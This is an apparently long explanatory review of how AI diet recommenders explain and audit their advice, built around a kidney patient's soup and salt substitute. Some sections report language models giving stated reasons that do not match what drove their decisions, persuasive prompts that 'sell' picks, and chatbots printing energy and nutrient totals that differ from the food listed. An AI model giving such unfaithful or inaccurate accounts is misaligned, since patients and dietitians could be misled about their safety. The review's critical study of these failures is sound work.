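*Semantic Modeling for Food Recommendation Explanations* (Padhiar, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Food Explanation Ontology, a formal vocabulary for answering people's questions about food recommendations. The ontology extends FoodKG and models three types of explanation.

A contextual explanation gives circumstances outside food and health, such as the season, the place or the user's budget. The paper's example recommends a cauliflower and potato curry because cauliflower is in season. For the man's soup, the explanation might be that lemons are cheap at the moment. His kidney disease would not count, because the ontology classes health separately from context. A contextual explanation can therefore be true but omit the only reason relevant to his safety.

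A contrastive explanation compares two options. The ontology collects facts in favour of one and "foils" that count against the other. In the example, butternut squash soup is recommended over broccoli cheddar soup because squash is in season and the user is allergic to broccoli. If the man asks, "Why half the salt and not a salt substitute?", the answer is that halving the salt removes twice as much sodium as switching to the 75/25 mix and adds no potassium, which matters because his blood potassium is already high.

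A counterfactual explanation shows how a recommendation would change if a fact about the user were different. If the user were pregnant, for example, the ontology's answer would forbid sushi and suggest a spinach frittata. The man might ask, "What if my kidneys were healthy?" A careful answer is that the salt substitute would then be a reasonable choice, but only if his blood potassium were also normal and he did not take an ACE inhibitor.

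Patients who ask "why?" probably want the contrastive kind most often, since they usually have an alternative in mind.

Padhiar and colleagues describe their method as post hoc, meaning it builds the explanation after the recommendation exists. It looks for facts that connect the user to the food, whichever program made the choice, so it would find that cauliflower is in season even if the recommender had not used the season. The auditor needs a trace, which gives the steps that led to the recommendation. Padhiar and colleagues include the trace in their list of explanation types but left it for later work. Their evaluation consisted of three sample questions that the ontology could answer, and no users took part.

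### Explanations taken from the mechanism

A program can give a faithful explanation fairly easily if it copies the reasons from the steps it ran. PFoodReq, the system that added diabetes guidelines to FoodKG queries, came close to this (Chen, Subburathinam and colleagues, 2021, *Personalized Food Recommendation as Constrained Question Answering*). It rewrites the user's question to include their allergies and limits, so a request for a breakfast with bread becomes a request for one with bread, without peanuts, and with 5 to 30 g of carbohydrate.

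Neural networks were poor at comparing numbers, so ordinary code first checks whether each recipe's carbohydrate is in range. If a recipe has 25 g and that is in range, the code replaces the number with the wording of the limit, so the network only has to match text. A developer could turn this directly into an explanation by listing the conditions and marking those the recipe meets.

The list would be only partly faithful, however, because a neural network still picks the final recipes and can return one that breaks a condition. The list also can't show why one recipe ranked above another that met the same conditions.

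Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-RAG Approach for Healthy Eating Index-Informed Personalized Food Recommendations*, use a score instead. The Healthy Eating Index rates a diet from 0 to 100 by how closely it follows the US dietary guidelines. Their system, from May 2026, works like this:

1. It calculates the index H for the user's recorded diet x.
2. A search by similarity retrieves candidate foods.
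3. For each candidate j, it recalculates the index as if the user had made the change, which gives ΔHⱼ = H(x with j) − H(x).
4. It ranks the candidates by αΔHⱼ + βCⱼ, where C measures how well the food fits the user's profile and α and β are weights.
5. A ChatGPT model receives the top candidates with their nutrient data. Its instructions are to recommend only from this list and to justify each choice by the expected improvement.

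Suppose that adding lentil soup would raise someone's index from 52 to 55. An explanation that the soup adds three points, mostly for beans, would give a number that affected the ranking but omit C, which might have mattered more. Also, only an instruction in the prompt restricts the model to the list, and the researchers did not measure how often the model followed it or copied the figures correctly.

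The man could receive a perfectly faithful explanation from this system and still be at risk. The index gives points for beans and vegetables and has no component for potassium, so it would favour a large bowl of his soup every day. The average index rose by 6.45 points when the researchers simulated the advice on 2,416 people from a US health survey, assuming that everyone followed it. No real users took part, and a higher index would not show that a kidney patient was safer.

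### Explanations written afterwards

*MOPI-HFRS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) completely separates choosing a food from explaining the choice. A graph model ranks foods by what the user tends to eat, how well each food matches their health needs, and variety. A language model then receives the user's needs, the food, and a few of the user's other foods marked healthy or unhealthy. It has to judge whether the food is healthy for that person and give reasons such as "high in sodium".

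This can be useful advice, but it doesn't explain the ranking, because the language model receives no information about how much taste or variety contributed. On average, 38% of the system's top 20 recommended foods matched at least one of the user's health needs in a test with seven nutrients, and 63% did in a test with 16. The others can't have been recommended for a health reason. The researchers scored the explanations by how closely the wording matched the correct health tags, so a high score means that the model repeated the right nutrients.

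Tessa, Cidjeu and colleagues (2026), in *A Lay User Explainable Food Recommendation System*, try to find out which features mattered to a recommendation before a language model explains it. They fit two decision trees (flowcharts of yes/no questions) to the recommender's results. One tree predicts the recommended recipe from facts about the user, and the other learns the user's preferences from facts about recipes. A method called SHAP then assigns an importance value to each fact, and GPT-4 or another model turns the values into prose.

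SHAP uses Shapley values, a formula from game theory for sharing out a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are n features, and v(S) is the model's output when it knows only the features in the set S. The value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The last bracket is the difference that i makes when it joins S, and the first bracket is a weight. The result is the average difference that i makes over all the orders in which the features could arrive.

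With two features, each has a half chance of arriving first. Suppose a program scores the 75/25 salt mix from 0 to 100 and gives it 80 for a person with no known problems. Kidney disease alone reduces the score to 0, raised blood potassium alone does the same, and so do the two together. Then:

- kidney disease: ½ × (0 − 80) + ½ × (0 − 0) = −40
- raised potassium: ½ × (0 − 80) + ½ × (0 − 0) = −40

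The two values add up to −80, which is exactly the fall from 80 to 0. Shapley values always add up to the total change in this way, which is part of their appeal. The value for kidney disease is −40, but if the man's kidneys were healthy the score would still be 0, not 40, because his potassium is enough to rule out the mix. A language model given these two numbers could easily write that his kidneys are half the reason, and he might conclude that the mix is half safe.

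Twenty features form more than a million combinations, so software usually approximates the sum or takes shortcuts that work for particular models.

Tessa and colleagues add another source of uncertainty, because their values describe the decision trees and not the recommender itself. This is odd, since their recommender runs on explicit rules that nutrition experts wrote, and it could have reported which rules it applied.

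In their own example, the user is a vegetarian who dislikes mushrooms, and the recommended recipe is spaghetti carbonara, which normally contains cured pork. Yet the sample explanation gives her vegetarian diet as one reason the dish suits her. Her diet has an importance of 0.5, but that number measures how much the fact influenced a prediction, not whether the dish is vegetarian. The prompt doesn't help, because it begins "Convince me" and so calls for an argument in favour of whatever the system picked.

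Nineteen people rated the explanations, and those from the GPT models averaged close to 4 out of 5. One rater preferred an explanation because it "sold it better", and another complained that GPT-4's text sounded like a commercial. These ratings measure how much people liked the text. The researchers warn that fluent, personal language can lead users to trust a system too much.

### Why a fluent reason may not be the cause

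A plain chatbot has no rules or scores to report, and it generates its reasons the same way it generates its advice, by predicting words. Suppose it tells the man to avoid salt substitutes "because of your kidneys". A dietitian would give the same reason, but the chatbot's training text contains many sentences like this, so the wording doesn't show whether his eGFR affected the answer.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested the explanations of models that decide whether patients qualify for clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, then asked again. GPT-4.1 changed its decision in 65.0% of cases and GPT-5 in 59.5%. In the remaining cases, the decision either depended on unstated reasons or did not depend on the stated ones. Some of the edits may also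 have been faulty, since a language model checked them. The study also includes a system that derives its decision and its reasons from the same formal rules, so they always match if the inputs are right.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at identifying the changes to a text that would alter their own decision. It also found that prompting a model to build on a written rationale made its explanations resemble human ones more closely but made them less faithful. A developer who tunes the prompt until the explanations read well may therefore be making them less faithful.

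Self-explanations still have some value. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people who read a model's explanation of its own answer better predicted how it would answer a changed question. This could help a dietitian guess when a tool will go wrong. The explanations also made people more confident, which is good only if their predictions are right.

### Checking the stated facts

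The easiest test is to compare every factual claim in an explanation with the food record. Mehta (2026), in *HELM*, a framework for evaluating recommenders that use language models, defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the reasons for the recommendation without made-up content. Experts rate this from 1 to 5, and a program calculates

faithfulness = verified claims / total claims

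Claims that contradict the record form one category, and claims that nobody can check, such as matters of taste or missing data, form another. In January 2026, Mehta reported results from 12 experts and 847 scenarios about films, books and restaurants:

| System | Experts' rating of faithfulness | Claims that matched the record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.02 | 81.7% |
| Older recommender with template explanations | 3.78 | 97.1% |
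| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 3.58 | 76.2% |
| P5, a model trained for recommendation | 3.45 | 84.3% |

These models are old, and current ones make fewer factual errors, but the experts gave the highest rating to explanations in which nearly a fifth of the claims failed the check. Dull templates that fill in blanks from the record were much more accurate.

Mehta states that 18.3% of GPT-4's explanations contained errors, but the formula counts claims, not explanations. If each explanation made four claims and errors were independent, about 55% of explanations would contain at least one error.

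An average is also the wrong measure for a patient. Suppose the explanation for the man's soup is that it has half the original salt, about 245 mg of sodium a bowl, plenty of fibre and little potassium. Three of the four claims are true, so the explanation scores 75%, but the false claim could hurt him. A diet recommender should withhold an explanation if any claim about a nutrient that the patient must limit fails the check or depends on a value missing from the food table.

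Despite its name, the formula doesn't test whether the stated reasons led to the recommendation. The soup is high in fibre, so that claim passes even if the program didn't use fibre content to choose the soup. Checking that a citation supports its claim doesn't test this either.

### Changing one fact

A tester can check whether a stated reason caused the advice by changing that reason and seeing whether the advice changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models on clinical questions, distinguishes the ability to give facts that really support the present answer from the ability to identify a realistic change that would make a different answer right. A model may have one ability without the other, so a tester should check both.

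Suppose the program tells the man that a salt substitute is unsuitable because of his kidney disease. A tester could run his case four times:

| eGFR | Blood potassium | ACE inhibitor | What a cautious program should do with the salt mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 5.1 | Yes | Reject it |
| 90 | 5.1 | Yes | Reject it, because his potassium is still high |
| 38 | 4.3 | Yes | Reject it, because of his kidneys |
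| 90 | 4.3 | No | Allow it |

If kidney disease were the only reason, the program would allow the mix in the second run. If it still rejects the mix, it is behaving safely, but its explanation was incomplete, and the man might think the mix is safe for him once his kidney results improve. If the program also rejects the mix in the last run, none of these facts explains its decision. It may reject salt substitutes for everyone, which is a defensible policy but not the reason it gave.

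The edited case must make sense. If the tester changes the eGFR to 90 but leaves the diagnosis of stage 3b kidney disease, the model may react to the contradiction, so the diagnosis has to change too. The tester should also change something irrelevant, such as the man's name or the order of his medicines. If the advice changes, the explanation has left out something that affected the advice but shouldn't have.

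### Asking again

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a single run is weak evidence. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes this point about faithfulness tests. If a chatbot recommends the salt mix in 3 of 20 runs on an unchanged case, one change of advice after an edit could be chance. The tester should run both the original and edited cases repeatedly and compare how often each recommendation occurs.

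HELM tests consistency with rephrased questions. It translates each question into German and back into English, then averages the similarity between the reply to the original question, r₀, and the reply to each of the rephrased versions in a set P:

consistency = (1/|P|) Σ cos(r₀, rₚ)

This works for film suggestions but isn't strict enough for patients. "Use half the salt" and "use a salt substitute" are similar enough that they could score highly, although only the first is safe for the man. A tester should compare the foods, the amounts and the stated reasons separately. If the advice stays the same in every run but the reasons change, the model is probably adding the reasons afterwards.

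### What explanations do to users

In *Nudging Healthy Choices*, a 2025 experiment by El Majjodi, Starke and colleagues, 240 people each chose one of six recipes, three healthier and three less healthy. Some saw only the recipes. Others also saw a traffic-light nutrition label, a short explanation written by GPT-3.5, or hashtags from the same model. On a scale from 4 (healthiest) to 12, people who saw explanations chose recipes that scored about 1.2 points better than those chosen by people who saw only the recipes. The improvement was 1.1 points with labels and about three-quarters of a point with hashtags.

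The differences between labels, explanations and hashtags were not statistically significant, so a fixed label did about as well as personalised text. The label is also harder to get wrong than personalised text, since the paper's own sample explanation recommends a 142-kcal dish of collard greens to people who want to gain weight.

The prompt told GPT-3.5 to persuade the user to prepare a healthy recipe or avoid an unhealthy one. The study therefore shows that persuasion works, at least for one choice on a screen. It would presumably work just as well if the program had misclassified the recipe.

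Other experiments also suggest that much of an explanation's effect comes from how it is presented. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), plain facts about sustainability did not change people's tourism and shopping choices, but framing the facts differently or mentioning what other people do changed them. In *Changing Salty Food Preferences with Visual and Textual Explanations* (2021), 200 people rated recipes containing ingredients such as oregano, which can make up for missing salt. A taste graphic and a short explanation raised the ratings from 4.33 to 4.54 out of 7. The effect is small but directly relevant to a man who may doubt that lemon and cumin can replace salt.

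The best evidence from daily life comes from *An Explanation Interface for Healthy Food Recommendations in a Real-Life Workplace Deployment* (De Croon, 2025), which reports on an app that 136 employees used to order meals from a company restaurant. The app's explanations showed the real weights in the ranking: 65% for the user's nutritional profile, 25% for past choices and 10% for popularity with similar users.

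Only 41 people remained to answer the final questionnaire after seven weeks. Of these, 36 found the explanations clear and 32 understood why the app recommended their meals, but only 22 felt that the meals matched their preferences. Changes in their diets were small and mixed, and there was no comparison group. Honest explanations seem to have improved understanding among motivated users, but the study can't show that they improved anyone's diet.

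Explanations do not clearly raise trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (November 2026), a study of health questions, found that explaining how a language model works had no significant effect on trust or on people's confidence in deciding when to rely on it, although one of two statistical tests suggested a small effect on trust. That explanation was about the technology in general, but a reason tailored to a patient's own kidneys is probably more persuasive, which makes it more dangerous when it is wrong.

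### Sources and results instead of a window into the model

Some people argue that patients don't need explanations of the model. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it worked. On this view, developers should show where a recommender's facts come from and prove in trials that its advice helps, without spending much effort on looking inside the model.

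User studies support including sources in explanations. For *HealthGenie*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven people before designing a diet assistant, and three said that telling reliable sources from unreliable ones was one of the biggest problems. Their assistant displays the relevant part of a knowledge graph next to the model's text. Users of De Croon's app opened the ingredient lists 961 times over 1,031 orders, and one asked, "how the hell do I know what Alfredo sauce is?" An explanation of the algorithm would not have given these users the facts they wanted about the food.

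The part about proven results is harder to apply, because aspirin had a long record in patients and diet recommenders have almost none in people with kidney disease. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) tested a nutrition chatbot in real use and found that adding language-model features had little or no effect on diet, well-being or engagement. A good average result in a trial might also hide harm to the few patients whose potassium is high. Until there are proven results for patients like him, somebody has to be able to check the individual recommendation.

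When code applies the limits, explaining a decision doesn't require seeing inside the language model. A log of the patient facts, food records and rules is a faithful explanation of why the program rejected the salt mix. The log also gives a dietitian the information needed to disagree, and under US rules on clinical software, one consideration is whether clinicians can review a recommendation's basis in this way. If a language model makes the choice, the only explanation available is the one it gives, and the clinical trial study shows how often such explanations fail. This is another reason to let code make any decision that could injure someone.

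The program can fill in a template from the log to tell the man: "Use half the salt and add lemon and cumin. Don't use a salt substitute unless your doctor agrees, because most contain potassium and yours was high in your last blood test." His dietitian can open the log entry behind this advice and see the potassium of 5.1, the test date, the rule that excludes added potassium salts and who approved it. If she thinks the advice is too strict for him, she can see which rule to change.

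## Checking AI meal plans against energy and nutrient targets

A diet program can explain its choices accurately and still produce a menu with too little food. An auditor can test for this fairly simply by collecting many AI meal plans, looking up every food in a trusted food composition table, adding up the energy and nutrients for each day, and comparing the totals with what the person needs. The auditor can also use these totals to check the ones the chatbot printed under the menu.

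Suppose the man with the soup asks a chatbot for a day's menu, and it prints a total of 1,900 kcal and 55 g of protein. Both figures fit his limits of 1,750 to 2,100 kcal and at most 56 g of protein. At typical values for these foods, the menu contains:

| Food | Energy (kcal) | Protein (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 g of dry oats with 200 ml of whole milk | 350 | 14 |
| One bowl of lentil soup | 190 | 12 |
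| Two slices of white bread | 160 | 5 |
| 100 g of cooked chicken breast | 165 | 31 |
| 150 g of cooked rice and 100 g of green beans | 230 | 6 |
| One tablespoon of olive oil | 120 | 0 |
| One apple | 95 | 0 |
| Total | 1,310 | 68 |

The menu is 440 kcal below his minimum and 12 g above his protein limit, although the printed total looked right. The example is invented, but real menus contain errors of this size.

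### Printed totals and the food on the plate

Çalık, Demiray and colleagues (2026), in *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility*, compared printed totals with the food itself. They gave four free chatbots the anonymised records of six women with polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal and metabolic condition, and asked for three-day plans with every food in grams. A dietitian who did not know which chatbot had written each menu entered the foods into BeBiS, a professional nutrition program. These are the daily averages for each chatbot's first set of plans:

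| Chatbot | Energy printed (kcal) | Energy in the food (kcal) | Carbohydrate printed (g) | Carbohydrate in the food (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 1,593 | 1,711 | 156 | 133 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,624 | 1,808 | 176 | 145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,539 | 1,008 | 153 | 66 |
| Mistral 2.0 | 1,553 | 1,493 | 152 | 120 |

All four models stated nearly the same energy for menus that ranged from about 1,000 to 1,800 kcal. The stated figure is probably closer to a conventional number for this kind of diet than to a sum of the energy in the foods on the menu. For all six women, Gemini's plan was labeled as at least 1,400 kcal but contained less than 1,200, a level at which diets need professional supervision.

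Checking the printed figures against each other does not catch this. Gemini's averages of 153 g of carbohydrate, 85 g of protein and 63 g of fat work out at 4 × 153 + 4 × 85 + 9 × 63 = 1,519 kcal, close to the 1,539 kcal it printed, even though the figures don't match the food. The carbohydrate error would be especially dangerous for someone who matches their insulin to the printed figure, because they could inject for 87 g of carbohydrate a day that they never eat.

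An average error can also understate how far off a single day typically is, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. Mistral's printed energy was 60 kcal too high on average, but the typical error on a single day was 172 kcal.

Work by Riccio and colleagues on stated food weights suggests one cause. They examined the probability each model assigned to every possible answer. The four worst models usually put most of the probability on one value between the energy of a typical serving and the correct result for the stated weight, so averaging several sampled answers doesn't help. Since these models overestimate small portions, they would also overestimate the total for a weight-loss menu made of small portions. Riccio and colleagues did not test the chatbots in the table, so this is only a plausible explanation.

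Prompt wording also affected the estimates. When the weight of a food doubled, Qwen3.5's estimate rose by 97% with detailed food-logging instructions but by only 62% with a plain question, which is how most people ask.

### An audit of 2,464 plans

Liu, Tao and Tu (2026) ran a much larger audit, described in *Auditing Nutritional and Behavioral Risk in Large Language Model–Generated Dietary Recommendations*, a paper the journal *JMIR AI* accepted in November 2026. They combined 11 user profiles, seven dietary goals and four tones of reply into 308 scenarios, then submitted each scenario to GPT-5 eight times to get 2,464 three-day plans. They also gave the same prompts to GPT-4o mini and three open-weight Qwen3 models.

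A program read the printed energy, protein, carbohydrate and fat from each plan and compared them with guideline limits for that type of user. A word list caught risky phrases such as "cheat day" and "detox". The researchers combined the two into one score:

risk = 0.6 × nutritional deviation + 0.4 × behavioural risk

The score can reach 1, but a plan with almost no food in it can't score above 0.6 if its wording is harmless. Nobody has checked the score against dietitians' judgement, and Liu and colleagues present it as a screening signal rather than a measure of safety.

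GPT-5's median score was 0.000, its mean 0.008 and its highest 0.117, but the median doesn't describe the worse half of the scores. For women in the second trimester of pregnancy, 26.3% of GPT-5's plans (about 59 of the 224 in the study's design) were below the audit's minimum of 2,200 kcal a day. The share was between 54.0% and 83.5% for the other four models.

Every profile was paired with every goal, so some prompts asked for weight loss during pregnancy, and a model that followed the request would produce a menu below the minimum. That is a fair test, since doctors generally advise against weight-loss diets in pregnancy. But the 26.3% rate includes these prompts, so it doesn't measure how often pregnant women who ask for an ordinary menu would get one below the minimum.

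A single minimum for all pregnant women also ignores differences in activity. *Dietary guidance for pregnant women using DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-4.0* lists estimated second-trimester needs of about 2,090 kcal for a mildly active woman and 2,880 kcal for a very active one. A check using the 2,200 kcal minimum would reject a correct plan for the mildly active woman and accept one that leaves the very active woman almost 700 kcal short. In that study, all nine of ChatGPT's plans provided over 5% less energy than the woman's own estimated need.

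The bigger problem is that the audit relied on the energy totals printed in the plans. Liu and colleagues recalculated energy from the listed foods in a sample of 25 plans. They could evaluate 23, and the printed total was within 10% of the recalculated one in only 13. GPT-4o mini overstated energy by a median of 21% and Qwen3-32B by 42%, although these medians come from a handful of plans. At a 42% overstatement, a plan with a printed total of 2,200 kcal contains about 1,550 kcal. The audit therefore probably underestimated the share of inadequate plans for both models.

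The worst-served group was people with type 2 diabetes for GPT-5 and pregnant women for the other four models, so an audit of one model can't replace an audit of another. For four of the five models, the worst-served group was the same in all eight sets of runs, so these failures were not due to chance. The tone of the reply made no difference to GPT-5's score.

### Shortfalls against a dietitian's menu

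Two studies from March 2026 compared AI meal plans with a menu that a dietitian had written for the same case. In *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents*, Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal (2026) asked five chatbots for a three-day weight-loss plan for each of four invented 15-year-olds: a boy and a girl with overweight, and a boy and a girl with obesity. The paper reports 60 three-day plans, but four teenagers and five chatbots make 20 three-day plans, or 60 daily menus.

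On average, the AI menus had 695 kcal less than the dietitian's, with 115 g less carbohydrate, 20 g less protein and 16 g less fat. Carbohydrate accounted for about two-thirds of the missing energy. In 95% of comparisons, the AI menu would be expected to fall between 1,473 kcal below the dietitian's and 82 kcal above it.

The prompts asked for weight loss without giving a calorie target. The dietitian did not restrict energy for the two overweight teenagers and cut about 500 kcal for the two with obesity. Part of the gap is therefore a disagreement about how strictly a growing teenager should diet. The chatbots' stricter plans are still more worrying, because strict dieting at that age can contribute to an eating disorder.

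In *Large Language Models as Clinical Nutrition Decision Tools*, Karakas, Calik and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbot versions for a three-day type 2 diabetes meal plan with a target of 1,800 kcal, which gave 18 daily menus.

| Author of the menu | Energy (kcal) | Carbohydrate (g) | Fibre (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 1,809 | 217 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,973 | 195 | 47 |
| ChatGPT-5 Instant | 1,617 | 143 | 29 |
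| ChatGPT-5 Thinking | 1,572 | 131 | 28 |
| ChatGPT-5 Auto | 1,567 | 137 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,466 | 116 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,413 | 119 | 32 |

The average AI menu was short by 208 kcal, 77 g of carbohydrate and 9.6 g of fibre. The fibre shortfall is relative to an unusually fibre-rich comparison menu. The average AI menu still had nearly 32 g of fibre, above the guidelines' minimum of 14 g per 1,000 kcal, or about 25 g for this diet.

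The evidence for the carbohydrate shortfall is stronger, because every chatbot supplied less than the 45 to 60% of energy from carbohydrate that the researchers took from the guidelines. But some diabetes guidelines set no fixed share, so a lower-carbohydrate menu is not necessarily wrong. It becomes dangerous when a patient takes a fixed dose of insulin and eats 77 g less carbohydrate than the dose is meant to cover.

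One dietitian's menu is a poor standard because another dietitian would write a different one. The dietitian's menus in Bilen and colleagues' study also got 36 to 37% of their energy from fat, slightly above the 25 to 35% range the dietitian worked from. It would be better to compare each plan with an acceptable range and report how many plans fall outside it.

Dobrowolski (2026), in *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets*, checked the energy content of longer plans from newer models. He asked ChatGPT (GPT-5.5), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Microsoft's Copilot for 35-day plans of 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 kcal a day, and allowed follow-up requests only for missing days, weights or ingredients. Typical shortfalls were 284 to 546 kcal, and only 71 of the 315 daily menus were within 10% of the target. None of the 35 days in Gemini's 2,000 kcal plan came within 10%, and the lowest had 1,103 kcal.

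Some menus left out the fat used in cooking, which may explain part of the shortfall. Two tablespoons of oil contain about 240 kcal, close to the average shortfall in ChatGPT's 2,000 kcal menus. The prompt also set a tight food budget, which may have lowered the totals.

### Passing the wrong test

Most of these studies use targets for healthy people, which may not suit patients. For sodium, Dobrowolski counted the days that had too little. ChatGPT's 2,000 kcal menus averaged 2.55 g and nearly always passed, but that average is too high for a patient limited to 2 g a day. The same menus averaged 3.7 g of potassium, and Dobrowolski marked down days with less than 3.5 g. For a patient who must also limit potassium, the days that failed could be safer than those that passed.

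Karakas and colleagues asked for vitamins and minerals, but no chatbot gave calculated daily amounts. A kidney patient who relied on the chatbots' figures would know roughly how many calories he was eating but not how much potassium.

Checking only energy totals can also miss shortfalls in important nutrients. *Evaluating the limits of AI-based nutritional advice for pregnant women* compared 20 daily plans from ChatGPT and Gemini with German reference values. Both chatbots' plans contained too little iodine, and Gemini's also contained too little folate and iron, which pregnant women need in larger amounts. Both also fell below the vitamin D target, but few ordinary diets reach it without a supplement.

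After stomach-reduction surgery, supplements can matter more than the menu. In *Guideline Compliance of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Diet Plans After Bariatric Surgery*, Bolat Yilmaz, Kenger and colleagues (2025) checked 360 one-day menus that three chatbots wrote for invented patients. For the first, liquid stage of the diet, neither ChatGPT-4o nor Grok-3 recommended thiamine (vitamin B1) to any patient, and ChatGPT-4o suggested a multivitamin to only 27.5%. Severe thiamine deficiency can cause lasting brain damage, and a calorie check would not detect that the supplement was missing.

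Software built for meal planning does better but still misses some nutrient targets. *ShanLiangRen* (2026) presents a planning agent that met every hard constraint, such as avoiding forbidden ingredients, in 300 test cases. When a nutrition specialist recalculated the plans from China's food tables, 78.9% of the nutrient targets were within the recommended range, the best result among the methods tested.

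### What the audits leave out

Nearly all of these studies gave each chatbot one attempt. Real users can complain that they are hungry or ask for more carbohydrate, which might improve a plan or introduce new errors. Results also vary when the same prompt is repeated. When Bolat Yilmaz and colleagues gave Grok-3 the prompt for one patient three times, the menus contained 214, 822 and 1,321 kcal. The first run took place nine months before the others, so an update could explain part of the difference, but the last two were on the same day.

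Current models probably do better than the ones in these audits, since developers have released newer models and several studies used free versions that were not the best available even then. The best models in Göz and colleagues' October 2026 test rarely stated an energy or protein target outside the patient's range, but the food in a plan may not add up to the stated target. The nutrition software also adds errors because its food tables are imperfect, but these errors are too small to explain a gap of 500 kcal.

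### How many plans reveal a rare failure

The average of a few dozen plans can show that a chatbot tends to provide too little food. It can't show that dangerous plans are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives the man a menu containing a potassium salt substitute 1% of the time. The chance that n independent plans are all clean is 0.99ⁿ. For 20 plans it is 82%, so an auditor who checked 20 would probably find nothing wrong. To reduce this chance to 5%, the auditor needs

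0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

About 300 clean plans in a row therefore support the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% are dangerous. As a shortcut, the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean plans is about 3/n, provided n is at least 30 or so. The exact figures are:

| Plans checked, all clean | Failure rate that the audit can't rule out |
|---|---|
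| 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one of the plans turns out to be dangerous, the auditor needs about 470 in total to support the same claim.

Most of the audits are far too small for this purpose. *Exploratory benchmarking of AI-generated diet plans for inherited protein metabolism disorders* used one three-day plan for each model and disorder, in diseases where too much of an ordinary nutrient can injure the patient. Even Liu and colleagues' 2,464 GPT-5 plans include only 224 for each user profile and eight for each exact scenario.

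The calculation also assumes that the plans are independent, but a model often gives similar answers to similar prompts. If an auditor invents 30 patients and requests ten plans for each, the effective number of plans is roughly

300 / (1 + (10 − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between plans for the same patient. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 plans count as about 55, and the failure rate that the audit can't rule out rises from 1% to about 5%.

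If 1% of the tool's menus are dangerous, someone who asks for a new one every week for a year has a 41% chance of receiving at least one dangerous menu.

Auditing several hundred plans for each kind of patient is practical if software adds up the totals, and developers should repeat the audit whenever they change the model. They can also run the same calculation on every plan before the user sees it. For the man's menu of 1,310 kcal, the program would reject the plan, prompt the chatbot for less chicken and more rice and oil, and calculate the new total itself instead of using the chatbot's figure.

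## What expert ratings, benchmarks and a trial with users show

A meal plan can meet every nutrient target and still not help someone who dislikes it or doesn't follow it. Researchers evaluate AI diet advice by asking experts to rate it, comparing it with a fixed set of correct answers (a benchmark), or giving the tool to people and measuring what happens to them. Expert ratings have the weakest link with health because they are opinions about a text. Anyone can check a benchmark score, but it depends on someone's judgment of which answers are correct. Only studies of users can show whether people eat differently or become healthier, and there are few of these.

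### Grading advice for patients with liver disease

Cirrhosis, or severe scarring of the liver, is a good test because the right diet changes with the patient's complications. *Guideline adherence and expert-rated potential safety concerns in AI-generated dietary advice* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses 36 invented cases. Twelve patients had stable cirrhosis, 12 had fluid in the abdomen (ascites), and 12 were recovering from hepatic encephalopathy, which is confusion caused by ammonia and other toxins that a failing liver no longer clears from the blood.

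In May 2026 the researchers submitted each case once to the free versions of four chatbots, which produced 144 answers. Three senior clinicians graded each answer against a seven-item checklist without knowing which chatbot had written it. They also recorded major errors and raised a harm flag if following the advice could plausibly injure the patient.

| Chatbot | Average checklist score (out of 7) | Answers with a major error (out of 36) | Answers with a harm flag |
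|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude | 6.97 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 6.94 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen | 6.44 | 11 | 8 |

Of the 17 answers with a major error, 16 were for patients recovering from encephalopathy, and most of the errors were about protein. Doctors once restricted protein in these patients because the body makes ammonia from it. Current guidelines recommend 1.2 to 1.5 g per kilogram of body weight a day, because muscle helps to clear ammonia and a low-protein diet causes muscle loss. Cutting protein is therefore not a cautious choice for everyone. A 70 kg patient recovering from encephalopathy should eat 84 to 105 g a day, at least one and a half times what the man with the soup should eat.

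Qwen gave wrong advice on protein in 11 of its 12 answers for these patients, yet the answers averaged 5.36 out of 7. Most of the points were for recommending small frequent meals, a late-evening snack and suitable protein sources.

At least four answers passed every checklist item but still contained a major error. Claude and DeepSeek together gave six answers with a major error, and by majority vote only one answer from each chatbot missed a checklist item. The checklist had no item on unnecessary fluid limits, which five answers in the study recommended.

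ChatGPT's error-free answers are encouraging, but the prompt asked specifically about protein, meal timing and food choices, which the checklist also covers. A patient who types one line doesn't give the chatbot these cues. All 12 answers about encephalopathy were error-free, but with so few answers, the error rate could still be as high as 22%, by the same calculation as for meal plans.

### Experts who disagree with one another

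*Med-Diet*, a system from Qilu Hospital in China, adds guidelines for 17 diseases and a fixed template to DeepSeek-R1, a general language model. The system first lists the patient's diagnoses and then writes a diet plan. Its evaluation used the records of 79 real patients. Twelve specialist doctors and two nutrition experts rated plans from Med-Diet and four general models from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy, safety and practicality, without knowing which system wrote each plan. Med-Diet averaged 4.09, followed by plain DeepSeek-R1 with 3.60. GPT-4o scored 3.33.

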